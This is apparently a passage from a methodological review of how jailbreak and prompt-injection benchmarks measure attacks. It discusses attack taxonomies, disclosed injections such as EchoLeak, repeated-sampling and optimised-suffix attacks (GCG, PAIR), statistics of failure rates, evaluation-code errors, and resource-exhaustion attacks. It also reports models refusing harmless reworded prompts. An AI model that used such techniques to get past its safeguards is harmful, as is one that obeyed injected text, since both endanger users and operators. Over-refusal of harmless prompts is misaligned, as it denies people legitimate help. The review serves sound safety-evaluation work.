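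The sample also over-represents partly successful attacks, because it combines roughly the first half of the competition's opening phase with every submission in that phase that triggered the email tool. The paper states that its finding needs replication on other adaptive attackers. For now, the finding is good evidence that static benchmarks contain too little obfuscation and structural spoofing to represent what this group of attackers tried, but it doesn't show which class a developer should defend against first.

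### Can software find the families from the text?

Damianakis and Psounis tested whether software could group the 4,663 curated templates by construction without labels, because labelling that many takes effort. They used an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and split the results into 33 clusters. An ordinary encoder groups texts by subject, so they also tried one instructed to represent the rhetorical strategy instead of the topic.

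They compared the clusters with the PIAtlas labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which corrects for chance much as kappa does:

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(C,L) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(C) + H(L)\right) - E[I]}$$

I(C, L) measures how much information the clusters C give about the labels L, E[I] is the amount expected by chance, and H measures how varied each grouping is. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The encoder scored 0.51 with the instruction and 0.36 without it.

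The instruction clearly helped, but 0.51 looks less impressive given that sorting the templates by source benchmark, without reading them, scores 0.40. Without ASB and its five wrappers, the instructed encoder scores 0.37 and sorting by benchmark scores 0.32.

In a map with ten clusters, two templates with identical techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Pairs picked at random shared a cluster 15% of the time. The clusters therefore reflect each benchmark's writing style at least as much as its methods of attack.

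This limits the approach's use for assessing coverage. It could help a developer find near-copies within one test set, since templates that use the same techniques tend to be grouped together. But it can't yet show that a new benchmark repeats an old one's techniques in different words, or that it contains a technique the old one lacks, so somebody still has to apply the labels.

The experiment also provides weak support for the authors' larger conjecture that successful injections form dense regions, one for each kind of construction, with gaps between them. They hope that testers could use a map of these regions to explore one class at a time. But they clustered benchmark templates without regard to whether the attacks worked, and they haven't yet compared a search guided by classes with an ordinary one.

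### Thirteen disclosed incidents

The paper also classifies thirteen vulnerabilities disclosed between 2024 and 2026 in commercial and open-source products. All the attacks used instruction manipulation. Five also used structural spoofing, two used social engineering, two used scenario framing, two used output coercion, and one used obfuscation. Documented variants add one more case of structural spoofing and one of obfuscation. No attack combined more than three classes.

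Four of the thirteen used only instruction manipulation in their main form. In one, researchers took over the Perplexity Comet browser agent with a plain instruction cleverly hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was more elaborate because its text was written as if to a human reader to get past a classifier. But much of its danger also came from delivery, since the assistant retrieved the malicious email without the user clicking anything.

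Obfuscation was common in the email competition but is nearly absent from these incidents. Many of the products may have had no filter that made disguising the text worthwhile, though thirteen cases are too few to tell. Security researchers and companies reported the incidents, so they are not a sample of criminal attacks. People are also more likely to publish an attack that works on a well-known product. Damianakis and Psounis warn against dropping the rarer classes from benchmarks on the basis of these incidents.

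The incidents show that a benchmark could cover all six classes and still miss what made these attacks work. Comet's spoiler tag and EchoLeak's automatic retrieval both count as delivery, so neither would affect a PIAtlas score. A tester who uses the taxonomy for an agent should therefore keep a separate list of the channels that can carry outside text, and test each one with at least some attacks from every class.

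## Repeated sampling of the same prompt

PIAtlas sorts attacks by the text the attacker writes, so it has no category for sending the same text again in the hope of a different answer. This can work because language models generate text partly at random. A model that refuses a request once may comply the next time, and a test that collects one response per prompt can easily miss this.

### How chance and settings change the answer

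At each step a model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature T controls how strongly the highest score wins:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. In a simplified case, the first token decides between refusing and complying, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the chance of complying rises to about 9%. At 0.5 it falls to about 0.01%, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so it always refuses. Raising the temperature can also make a model safer, because a model that would probably have complied refuses more often.

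Chouldechova and colleagues saw both effects when they re-tested the attack that tries 49 combinations of generation settings. On Llama 2 chat models, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. With 49 responses per prompt, those small chances added up, so many more prompts succeeded at least once. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from combining them with many attempts.

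Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss by sampling only one response per request. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models, without any jailbreak, and compared one response at temperature 0 with 10,000 responses at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

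| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tie in the first column and are ten points apart in the second. All five are fairly small open-weight models released before 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

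### The arithmetic of repeated trials

Let p be the probability that one response is a failure. One response is then safe with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each sample has a p = 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n = 1,000 independent samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is one, but some runs of 1,000 contain two or more and others contain none. The calculation is the same for one attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times and for 1,000 users who each send it once.

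A tester who has seen no failures faces the reverse problem. The highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the p for which a clean run has a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean responses, the limit is about 1%. A model that fails on 1% of responses would still produce 300 clean ones about one time in twenty. With a 1% failure rate, a million similar requests would produce 10,000 failures.

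Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean responses. Doing that for each of the 264 seed prompts in the MLCommons benchmark would take nearly 800,000 responses per model, before the tester tries any attacks. The limit from 300 clean responses applies to a single prompt only if they all answer that prompt. If each response answers a different prompt, the limit applies to the average failure rate over prompts of that kind, and the model could still fail half the time on some of them.

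Angell and colleagues avoid some of this expense with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw responses x from the copy, and correct for the change:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model. Some published estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too small to check, because even 10,000 responses without a single failure only rule out rates above 0.03%.

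### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers sometimes run electronic parts under heat or vibration to bring out rare faults quickly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. The test used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B.

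Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by drawing three responses per prompt at temperature 0. For a deeper test, Broadwater then drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The paper gives the fullest results for two of the models at temperature 0.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with three responses (1 is best) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful responses among 100 per prompt | 1.3% | 5.4% |
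| Harmful responses or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| The same, plus gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid a large difference in reliability, because two models with similar scores had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.5. The factor is 2.5 under the broadest definition of failure, 4.2 if only harmful responses count, and 11.4 if unclear refusals count but gibberish doesn't.

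The difference in depth can't explain the contrast between the scores and the failure rates. Three responses per prompt and 100 responses per prompt estimate the same average, and the larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. The paper's scoring rule gives 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for an unclear refusal and 0 for anything else. Applied to Gemma's results in the deeper test, this gives

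$$0.805 + 0.5 \times 0.141 \approx 0.876$$

which is well below 0.978. The same calculation for GPT-OSS gives 0.924 instead of 0.989. Chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large with about 270 responses per model, so the two tests probably differed in something else, such as how the judge scored the responses.

Temperature 0 is also an odd setting for the main result, because in principle the model gives the same response all 100 times. Small numerical differences between runs can introduce some variation, but 100 near-copies provide much less information than 100 independent responses. Raising the temperature to 0.8 made little difference to three of the models, but GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%.

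For all four models, fewer prompts went without a failure in the deeper test than in the shallow one. Sampling each prompt more times would produce this result even if the scoring were identical, since each prompt has more chances to fail.

### Average rates and individual prompts

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater goes further and claims that tests that sample each prompt only a few times systematically underestimate the risk of failure. In a larger experiment from September 2026, reported in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater drew five responses to each of 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts and then, in a separate run, 150 responses to each. The experiment shows that tests with few samples underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but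 not the average failure rate.

| | 5 responses per prompt | 150 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B: unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B: unsafe responses | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Gemma 3n E4B: prompts that failed at least once | 84 | 290 |

Under the same definition of failure, Gemma's failure rate was about 30 times as high in the February test as in the September test. The February test used a much smaller set of prompts, and the September test's system prompt apparently told the model to refuse harmful requests. A failure rate therefore depends on the prompts and settings as well as the model, and a tester who changes any of these has to measure it again.

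The September figures also show that failure rates vary widely between prompts. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time on Qwen, five responses per prompt would have produced at least one failure on about 1,840 of the 5,694 prompts, and 150 responses per prompt would have done so on practically all of them. The real numbers are much lower because failures are concentrated in a minority of prompts.

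An average failure rate can mislead because different wordings of the same request can have very different rates. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Qwen 2.5 7B, the estimated failure rate was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase.

| | Failure rate per response | Chance of a failure in 10 responses |
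|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Worst paraphrase | 45% | 99.7% |
| True average of the two | 22.5% | 50% |
| Formula applied to the average rate | 22.5% | 92% |

Putting the average rate of 22.5% into the formula gives 92%, but one prompt almost certainly fails and the other almost certainly doesn't. When rates differ between prompts, using the average always overstates the share of prompts that will fail, and it hides which prompt needs fixing. This example is extreme because the paraphrase is the worst of 25, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be higher than that prompt's true rate.

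A better forecast allows each prompt its own rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. After fitting the curve to a few responses per prompt, a tester can predict the share of prompts that will fail at least once in N responses:

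$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,\,b)}$$

B is the Beta function. The September experiment allows a rough check of this approach. A curve fitted to the published five-response results predicts about 1,460 failing prompts for Qwen after 150 responses, close to the actual 1,554. For Gemma it predicts about 210, but the actual number was 290. The method is much better than assuming one rate for all prompts, but it can miss much of the risk when failures are rare, because five responses reveal little about prompts that fail once in a hundred responses.

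Testers can also choose which prompts to sample further. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the prompts' wording and the five-response results, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the failures that later appeared on Qwen and 19% of those on Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. Starting with the top-ranked prompts would save effort, but most of the hidden failures were lower in the ranking.

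### Testing the independence assumption

The formula for n trials assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of failure. This is a reasonable approximation when a tester repeatedly sends one prompt to an unchanged model in new conversations, since each response is randomly sampled again. The assumption does not hold if the test reuses the same random seed, if a cache returns a stored answer, or if the provider updates the model or blocks the account partway through. It also does not hold if an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

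Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that shared conditions on the provider's servers could make the margins of error too narrow. None of the experiments above tests independence directly. The September results at least suggest that each prompt's rate is fairly stable, because 764 of the 771 prompts that failed in Qwen's short run failed again in the long one. A tester could check independence more carefully by grouping the responses by day or server and seeing whether failures cluster more than chance would explain.

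Responses to different prompts can't simply go into one pool either. Several responses to the same prompt tend to agree, so they add less information about the average than the same number of responses to new prompts. With M prompts and m responses to each, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent responses, where ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. The curve fitted to Qwen's results implies that ρ is about 0.63. Five responses per prompt are then worth about 8,100 independent ones in total, and 150 per prompt are worth about 9,000. Drawing thirty times as many responses made the estimate of the average only slightly more precise, although it doubled the number of failing prompts found. A tester who wants an average rate should therefore add prompts, and one who wants to find weak prompts should add repeats.

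### The judge's mistakes add up too

Every extra response gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If its mistakes are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will flag at least one of 100 safe responses 63% of the time. With 10,000 responses per request, as in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have the same effect. Their judge's rate must have been lower than that on Olmo 3, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests, but it may have been higher on other models.

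Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Every request counted as a success under a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, compared with 80% under a judge trained on human preferences and 50% under a language model following detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

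With a single response per request, all three judges had scored the same model at 0%. Even the lowest estimate after 100 responses is far higher, so false alarms probably don't explain the whole increase. But the informal reading had no written criteria, and the experiment covers only one old model.

### Combining optimised attacks with repeated sampling

Repeated sampling also works on prompts that an attacker has already altered. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked how an attacker with a fixed amount of computing should divide it between improving a prompt and drawing more responses to it. In simplified form, the limit is

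$$\sum_{t=1}^{S}\left(C_{\text{opt}} + n_t\,C_{\text{sample}}\right) \le B$$

where S is the number of rounds of improvement, $n_t$ is the number of responses drawn in round t, the two C's are the costs of one round of improvement and one response, and B is the budget. Standard evaluations of optimised attacks usually spend almost all of B on improvement and then draw a single response at temperature 0.

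Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on four open-weight models with 100 requests from HarmBench. They tried drawing all the responses at the end, spreading them evenly over the attack's rounds of improvement, and concentrating them in the last few rounds. All three schedules did much better than a single response and differed little from each other. With the same amount of computing, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. It also matched the usual result with as little as a hundredth of the computing, because one round of improvement takes as much computing as dozens or hundreds of responses.

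Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. With one response per request, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 73% against Gemma and 65% against Llama.

The rounds of refinement often did little to improve the prompt. When the researchers compared each round's prompt with the first one, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better ones. If an attack samples a response in every round, much of its success may therefore come from the number of attempts. This is a problem for a taxonomy because a tester could credit a rewriting method with results that come mostly from repetition.

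To check for false alarms, the researchers labelled 400 of the responses that the judge had flagged. Of the flagged responses, 59% were real violations in runs with a single response, and 54% were in runs where the judge had flagged only one of many responses. After correction, GCG's success rate on Gemma with 50 responses fell only from 73% to 70%. This correction is probably too small, because it assumes the judge's errors are independent, and a judge that misreads a model's style once is likely to misread it again. The corrected single-response rates don't follow from the stated method, since 59% of 25% is 15% and the paper reports 20%.

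All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the gain on a large current model could be quite different. Comparing one response with 50 is still useful because both use the same attacks and the same judge.

### An attack family or a measure of depth

Sending a plain request many times is an attack in itself, and it can work about as well as much more elaborate ones. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses per request from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2 and obtained at least one success on 83% of requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on that model and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the exact difference between their results means little. But a taxonomy that omits repetition misses a serious attack that needs its own defences, such as watching for accounts that keep repeating a refused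 request.

Repetition can also strengthen an attack from any other family, so the number of responses drawn is a measure of how thoroughly each attack was tested. If a tester draws 100 responses per request for the sampling row of a table and only one for role-play, the two rows aren't comparable, just as the success rates based on 392 responses and on one aren't.

A taxonomy should include repeating the plain request, or changing the generation settings, as an attack family. A benchmark should also state the number of responses per prompt for every family, as a measure of depth. A customer with API access can often choose the temperature, but an ordinary chat user usually can't. If the attacker can't change the settings, they are part of the test conditions.

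To claim coverage of the sampling family, a benchmark should draw many responses to each plain request at a temperature above 0, and report the number of responses and the sampling settings.

A benchmark should give plain and attacked prompts the same number of responses, so that the difference between them reflects the attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. A rewriting attack, which rewords requests, had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses, while a fictional-story attack had a 32% success rate with a single response. With up to five responses each, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates at several response budgets,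 which would show where the rankings change.

A benchmark should report both the average failure rate per response and the share of prompts that failed at least once, because the September experiment shows that one can stay the same while the other doubles. Reporting counts for each prompt would be better still. For prompts that never failed, the benchmark should give the highest failure rate consistent with the sample. Broadwater suggests that 20 to 50 responses per prompt are enough for a stable estimate. That may be true of an average, but a prompt with 50 clean responses could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

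Cost is a weak reason to draw only a few responses per prompt, at least with small models. Broadwater puts the cost of testing 225 prompts, including the judge, at about $0.06 per model with three responses per prompt and $0.95 with 50.

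## Perturbed prompts and the effect of code and budget

An attacker who gets a refusal can change the prompt and try again. Attacks in the perturbation family change the form of the prompt but not the request, in three main ways.

| Kind of change | What the attacker alters | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Letters, spacing, accents or invisible characters | The words a person would read |
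| Rewording | Vocabulary and sentence structure | The request |
| Optimised strings | Extra tokens chosen by a search method | The original request, with extra text that a user could actually type |

Character edits rarely change a prompt's meaning, although too many make it unreadable. Rewording is riskier because a paraphrase can make a harmful request harmless without the tester noticing. An optimised string leaves the request readable, but the search for it may find a token sequence that no typed text can produce.

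According to *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (2026), most researchers study character edits and rewording separately, so combinations of the two have had less attention.

### Sampling from a family that nobody can list

A request with 60 letters has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, versions that differ only in capitalisation. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token suffixes. A test set can include only a tiny fraction of these variants, so a tester has to define a process that generates variants and sample from it. For character edits, the process might be a program that changes 5% of the letters at random. For optimised strings, it is a run of the search method, since a random string is unlikely to work.

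The result then applies only to that process. Even if every misspelling in a large random sample gets a safe response, a rare one outside the sample might still succeed every time, and an attacker would look for that one.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) test rewording fairly carefully in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They wrote four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. The indirect question changes the framing as well as the wording, so it isn't a pure perturbation. They made the paraphrases by translating each request into another language and back, and kept only those whose similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88 on a standard text-matching score. Every model received the same texts.

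The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe response.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single version | Any of the five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

No version was the most dangerous for every model. Only one of the 20 comparisons between a new version and the original showed a statistically significant increase in unsafe responses. The models failed on different requests in different versions, so a tester who tried only the "worst" rewording would miss many failures.

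A model also has more chances to fail on five versions of a request than on one, so Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times at temperature 0 to two of the models. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. This rules out random variation in the responses as the main cause but, as they acknowledge, not judging errors that depend on the wording. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, independently for each version, the four new versions would make nearly 4% of requests look newly unsafe, compared with the smallest increase in the table of 5.4 points.

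A model checked whether each new version kept the original intent. It approved 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Removing the rejected versions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total just slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%. But the same model also judged the responses, so it could have repeated the same misreading in both steps.

On average, one version found 53% of the failures that all five found together, and three versions found 85%. Zhou and colleagues warn that these figures apply only to their five versions, three of which came from the same Chinese translation software. They still suggest budgeting for about three versions, but the data don't support that number for other kinds of rewording.

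Rewording can also make a model refuse more often. Between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one other version. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines the same problem by testing groups of paraphrases that share a single intent.

### The errors that AdversariaLLM corrected

Optimised strings depend on software, and the software can be wrong. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox for testing open-weight models, with twelve attack algorithms, six datasets and thirteen judges. (The abstract counts seven datasets, perhaps because one comes in two sizes.)

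The twelve algorithms cover only six kinds of attack. Five search for strings of tokens (GCG, two of its descendants, and two others). Only one, Best-of-N, makes small random edits to characters. Of the rest, two are multi-turn attacks, two use handwritten templates, one rewrites requests, and one changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, which no user can do by typing.

The developers corrected several errors that they had found in existing tools.

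| Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Incomplete token filter | The search keeps token sequences that typed text can't produce |
| Wrong chat template | The markers around each turn differ from those the model's developer uses |
| Misplaced whitespace or end-of-turn tokens | The search aims for a response that the model wouldn't naturally give |
| Faulty batching | A prompt gets a different response when the software processes it alongside others |

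The filter error occurs because a model's tokeniser can merge characters from the end of the request with characters from the start of the suffix. Older filters checked only the suffix and missed these merges, while the new one checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, the new filter rejected 56.4% of candidates and an older one rejected 54.7%. The difference is small on average but affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, 15% of the candidates that had passed the old filters were impossible to type.

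For batching, the developers counted how many tokens of a response matched the response the model gave when it processed the prompt alone. The average across six models rose from 22.1 to 55.6 tokens, although it fell for one model.

### What the 28% improvement means

The developers report that correcting the token errors raised attack success by "up to 28%". They measured this by running GCG against Llama 2 7B on all of HarmBench's requests except those about copyright. They sent the current prompt to the model at every step of the search and counted a request as a success if any step produced a violation.

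They don't specify whether 28% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Percentage points seem more likely, because Tim Beyer, the toolbox's lead author, had used the number that way eight months earlier in a position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). That paper reports running GCG against the same model on 100 HarmBench requests. Llama 2 starts every response with an invisible whitespace token. After 250 steps, GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when the code allowed for this token and 63% when it didn't. Beyer and colleagues call this 28-point drop a 28% reduction. In relative terms, the success rate was 44% higher with the correct code.

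With 100 requests, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so the effect is almost certainly real. But it was measured on one old model with an unusual first token, and other models may show a much smaller effect.

In a second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Setup | Success rate of GCG |
|---|---|
| Reference setup | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
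| Older token filter | 78% |
| Non-English characters allowed | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Each figure again comes from 100 requests, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences, but the drop to 47% is far too large for that. Someone who left out the system message would greatly overestimate how robust the model is in the recommended setup.

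### How broken code counts as coverage

Suppose a tester attacks 100 requests with optimised suffixes, each of which would work half the time if the model received it correctly. A formatting error spoils 90 of the prompts, so only ten deliver the attack and about five succeed. The tester reports a success rate of about 5% instead of 50%, and the coverage table lists 100 attempts with optimised strings when only ten were valid.

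Errors can also exaggerate an attack's success. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations of GCG, including HarmBench's, often failed to exclude control tokens and other input that an ordinary user can't send. Success with such input doesn't show that a user could attack the model that way.

A sensible precaution is to run every attack first on a model known to be vulnerable to it. If the attack fails there, the code is probably broken. This test wouldn't catch the whitespace error, which depends on the target model, so Beyer and colleagues also urge developers to check by hand that the attack's target response matches the tokens the model actually produces.

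Even correct code can make some models look safer than they are. Most of these searches try to make the response begin with a stock phrase of agreement such as "Sure, here", and a model that normally agrees in different words is harder to optimise against.

### Noise in the rest of the test

Beyer and colleagues argue that these coding problems are only one reason safety evaluations are unreliable. Most datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the true rate could be from 42% to 58%.

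Judges add further error. The researchers had two common judges label 5.3 million responses, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks. The researchers also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an automated judge, o1 looked significantly safer under attack (p = 0.004), but with human labels the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, also found that the usual checks on judges do not account for how much the style of responses varies with the attack and the model.

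When requests are translated, the measured success rate of an attack can depend entirely on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under one that assessed the content. In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers read from the model Vicuna, the model had misunderstood the task and only translated the request back into English, even though the request may have kept its meaning in translation.

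The position paper includes the counterarguments that small datasets make research faster and cheaper, and that other areas of machine learning have progressed despite flawed measurements. These are reasonable defences of research that aims to find better attacks, where a large improvement will often be visible despite the noise. They don't help someone deciding whether a particular model resists perturbation, because that depends on the actual success rate.

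### Risk plotted against computing effort

Beyer and colleagues also object that researchers compare attacks with very different budgets. With its original default settings, GCG runs the target model 256,000 times per request just to test candidate suffixes, while the rewriting attack PAIR needs at most 60 responses from the target. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the queries, time and computing operations each attack uses, with separate figures for finding a prompt and for sampling responses to it.

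Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, turned this idea into a graph. They estimate the operations needed for a model with N parameters to process L tokens as

$$C \approx 2NL$$

and add up the cost of the target model, the judge, and any searching or rewriting. For each attack they plot the average computing spent per request against the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. They also report how much computing it takes to succeed on half the requests.

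Attacking Qwen 2.5 with GCG took 20 trillion operations on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter model. With a set of ready-made templates, the increase was only from 8 to 23 trillion. A tester who used only GCG would therefore greatly overestimate how much a model's size protects it.

The budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose each attempt at random misspelling uses one unit and has a 10% chance of working on 60% of requests, but never works on the others. A suffix search uses 50 units and then works on 80% of requests. Misspelling ranks higher when the budget per request is below 50 units, and the suffix search ranks higher from 50 units up.

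| Budget per request | Misspelling succeeds on | Suffix search succeeds on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 39% | 0% |
| 20 units | 53% | 0% |
| 50 units | 60% | 80% |
| 100 units | 60% | 80% |

A tester who stops at 20 units will conclude that misspelling is the only threat, but at 50 units the suffix search is clearly worse for the defender than misspelling.

Ehghaghi and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3 4B. The templates needed 21.2 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests and PAIR needed 31.3 trillion, so the templates were better for an attacker with little computing power. But after ten queries, PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests and the templates on 86%. The two attacks use different amounts of computing per query, so their ranking depends on whether the budget limits computing or queries.

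PAIR's 98% success rate may be too high, because the judge compared each response with the rewritten prompt instead of the seed prompt. In one of the paper's examples, ten rounds of rewriting turned a request about illegal downloads into one about legal software, and the judge still counted the harmless answer as a success.

The results for GCG have the opposite problem, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped the search after ten steps of 128 candidates each, 0.5% of the default total. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests against Qwen3 4B, so they list the budget needed to reach 50% as infinite, although the result shows only that ten steps weren't enough.

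Ten steps did reveal a weakness in a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. The training meant that the templates and PAIR took more resources to use, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language. A good result on reworded prompts therefore doesn't show that a model resists optimised strings.

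### What "perturbation covered" should mean

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that test reports give response limits, stopping rules, calls to other models, and the attacker's access to the target. For perturbation, a report also needs to state:

- which kinds of change the tester used, and the rule or program that generated them
- how many variants of each seed prompt the tester sent, and how many responses each received
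- who or what checked that the meaning survived, and how many variants failed
- how many steps and candidates each search used, with search and sampling costs listed separately
- the software version, chat template, system message and number format
- whether each attack worked on a model known to be vulnerable
- whether the judge compared responses with the seed prompt, and how often it erred on each kind of change

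In an honest entry, a tester might report that they sent 50 random misspellings of each of 200 requests, ran a suffix search for 250 steps on 100 of those requests, and didn't test paraphrases. A reader would then know that the model might still comply with a simple paraphrase.

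## Resource-exhaustion attacks: from an untested category to a test

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a model write or reason for much longer than its task requires. The response can be harmless and even correct, because the attacker is trying to run up a bill or slow down a service. Iyer and colleagues found no such attack in the six benchmarks they audited.

Long responses are expensive because a model runs a full pass through its network for every token it generates and holds data about the conversation in memory until it finishes. Reasoning models also generate tokens for intermediate steps before they answer, which users often can't see. Many chat services charge a flat fee or nothing, so the company running the service pays for the extra tokens. Running up somebody else's bill this way is called denial of wallet.

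### Why an attack success rate misses them

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unnecessary work in documents that a model consulted to answer a question. The model did the work in its reasoning, then usually answered the question about as well as it did without the attack. A judge looking for harmful content would give this attack a success rate of zero, however much extra reasoning it caused. Three guardrails (programs that screen text for attacks) also failed to flag it.

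Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) found in *BenchOverflow* that several models declined a request but still wrote thousands of tokens, explaining the refusal or doing part of the task. A judge that checks for refusals would mark those responses as safe despite their length.

### The 46-fold increase in reasoning

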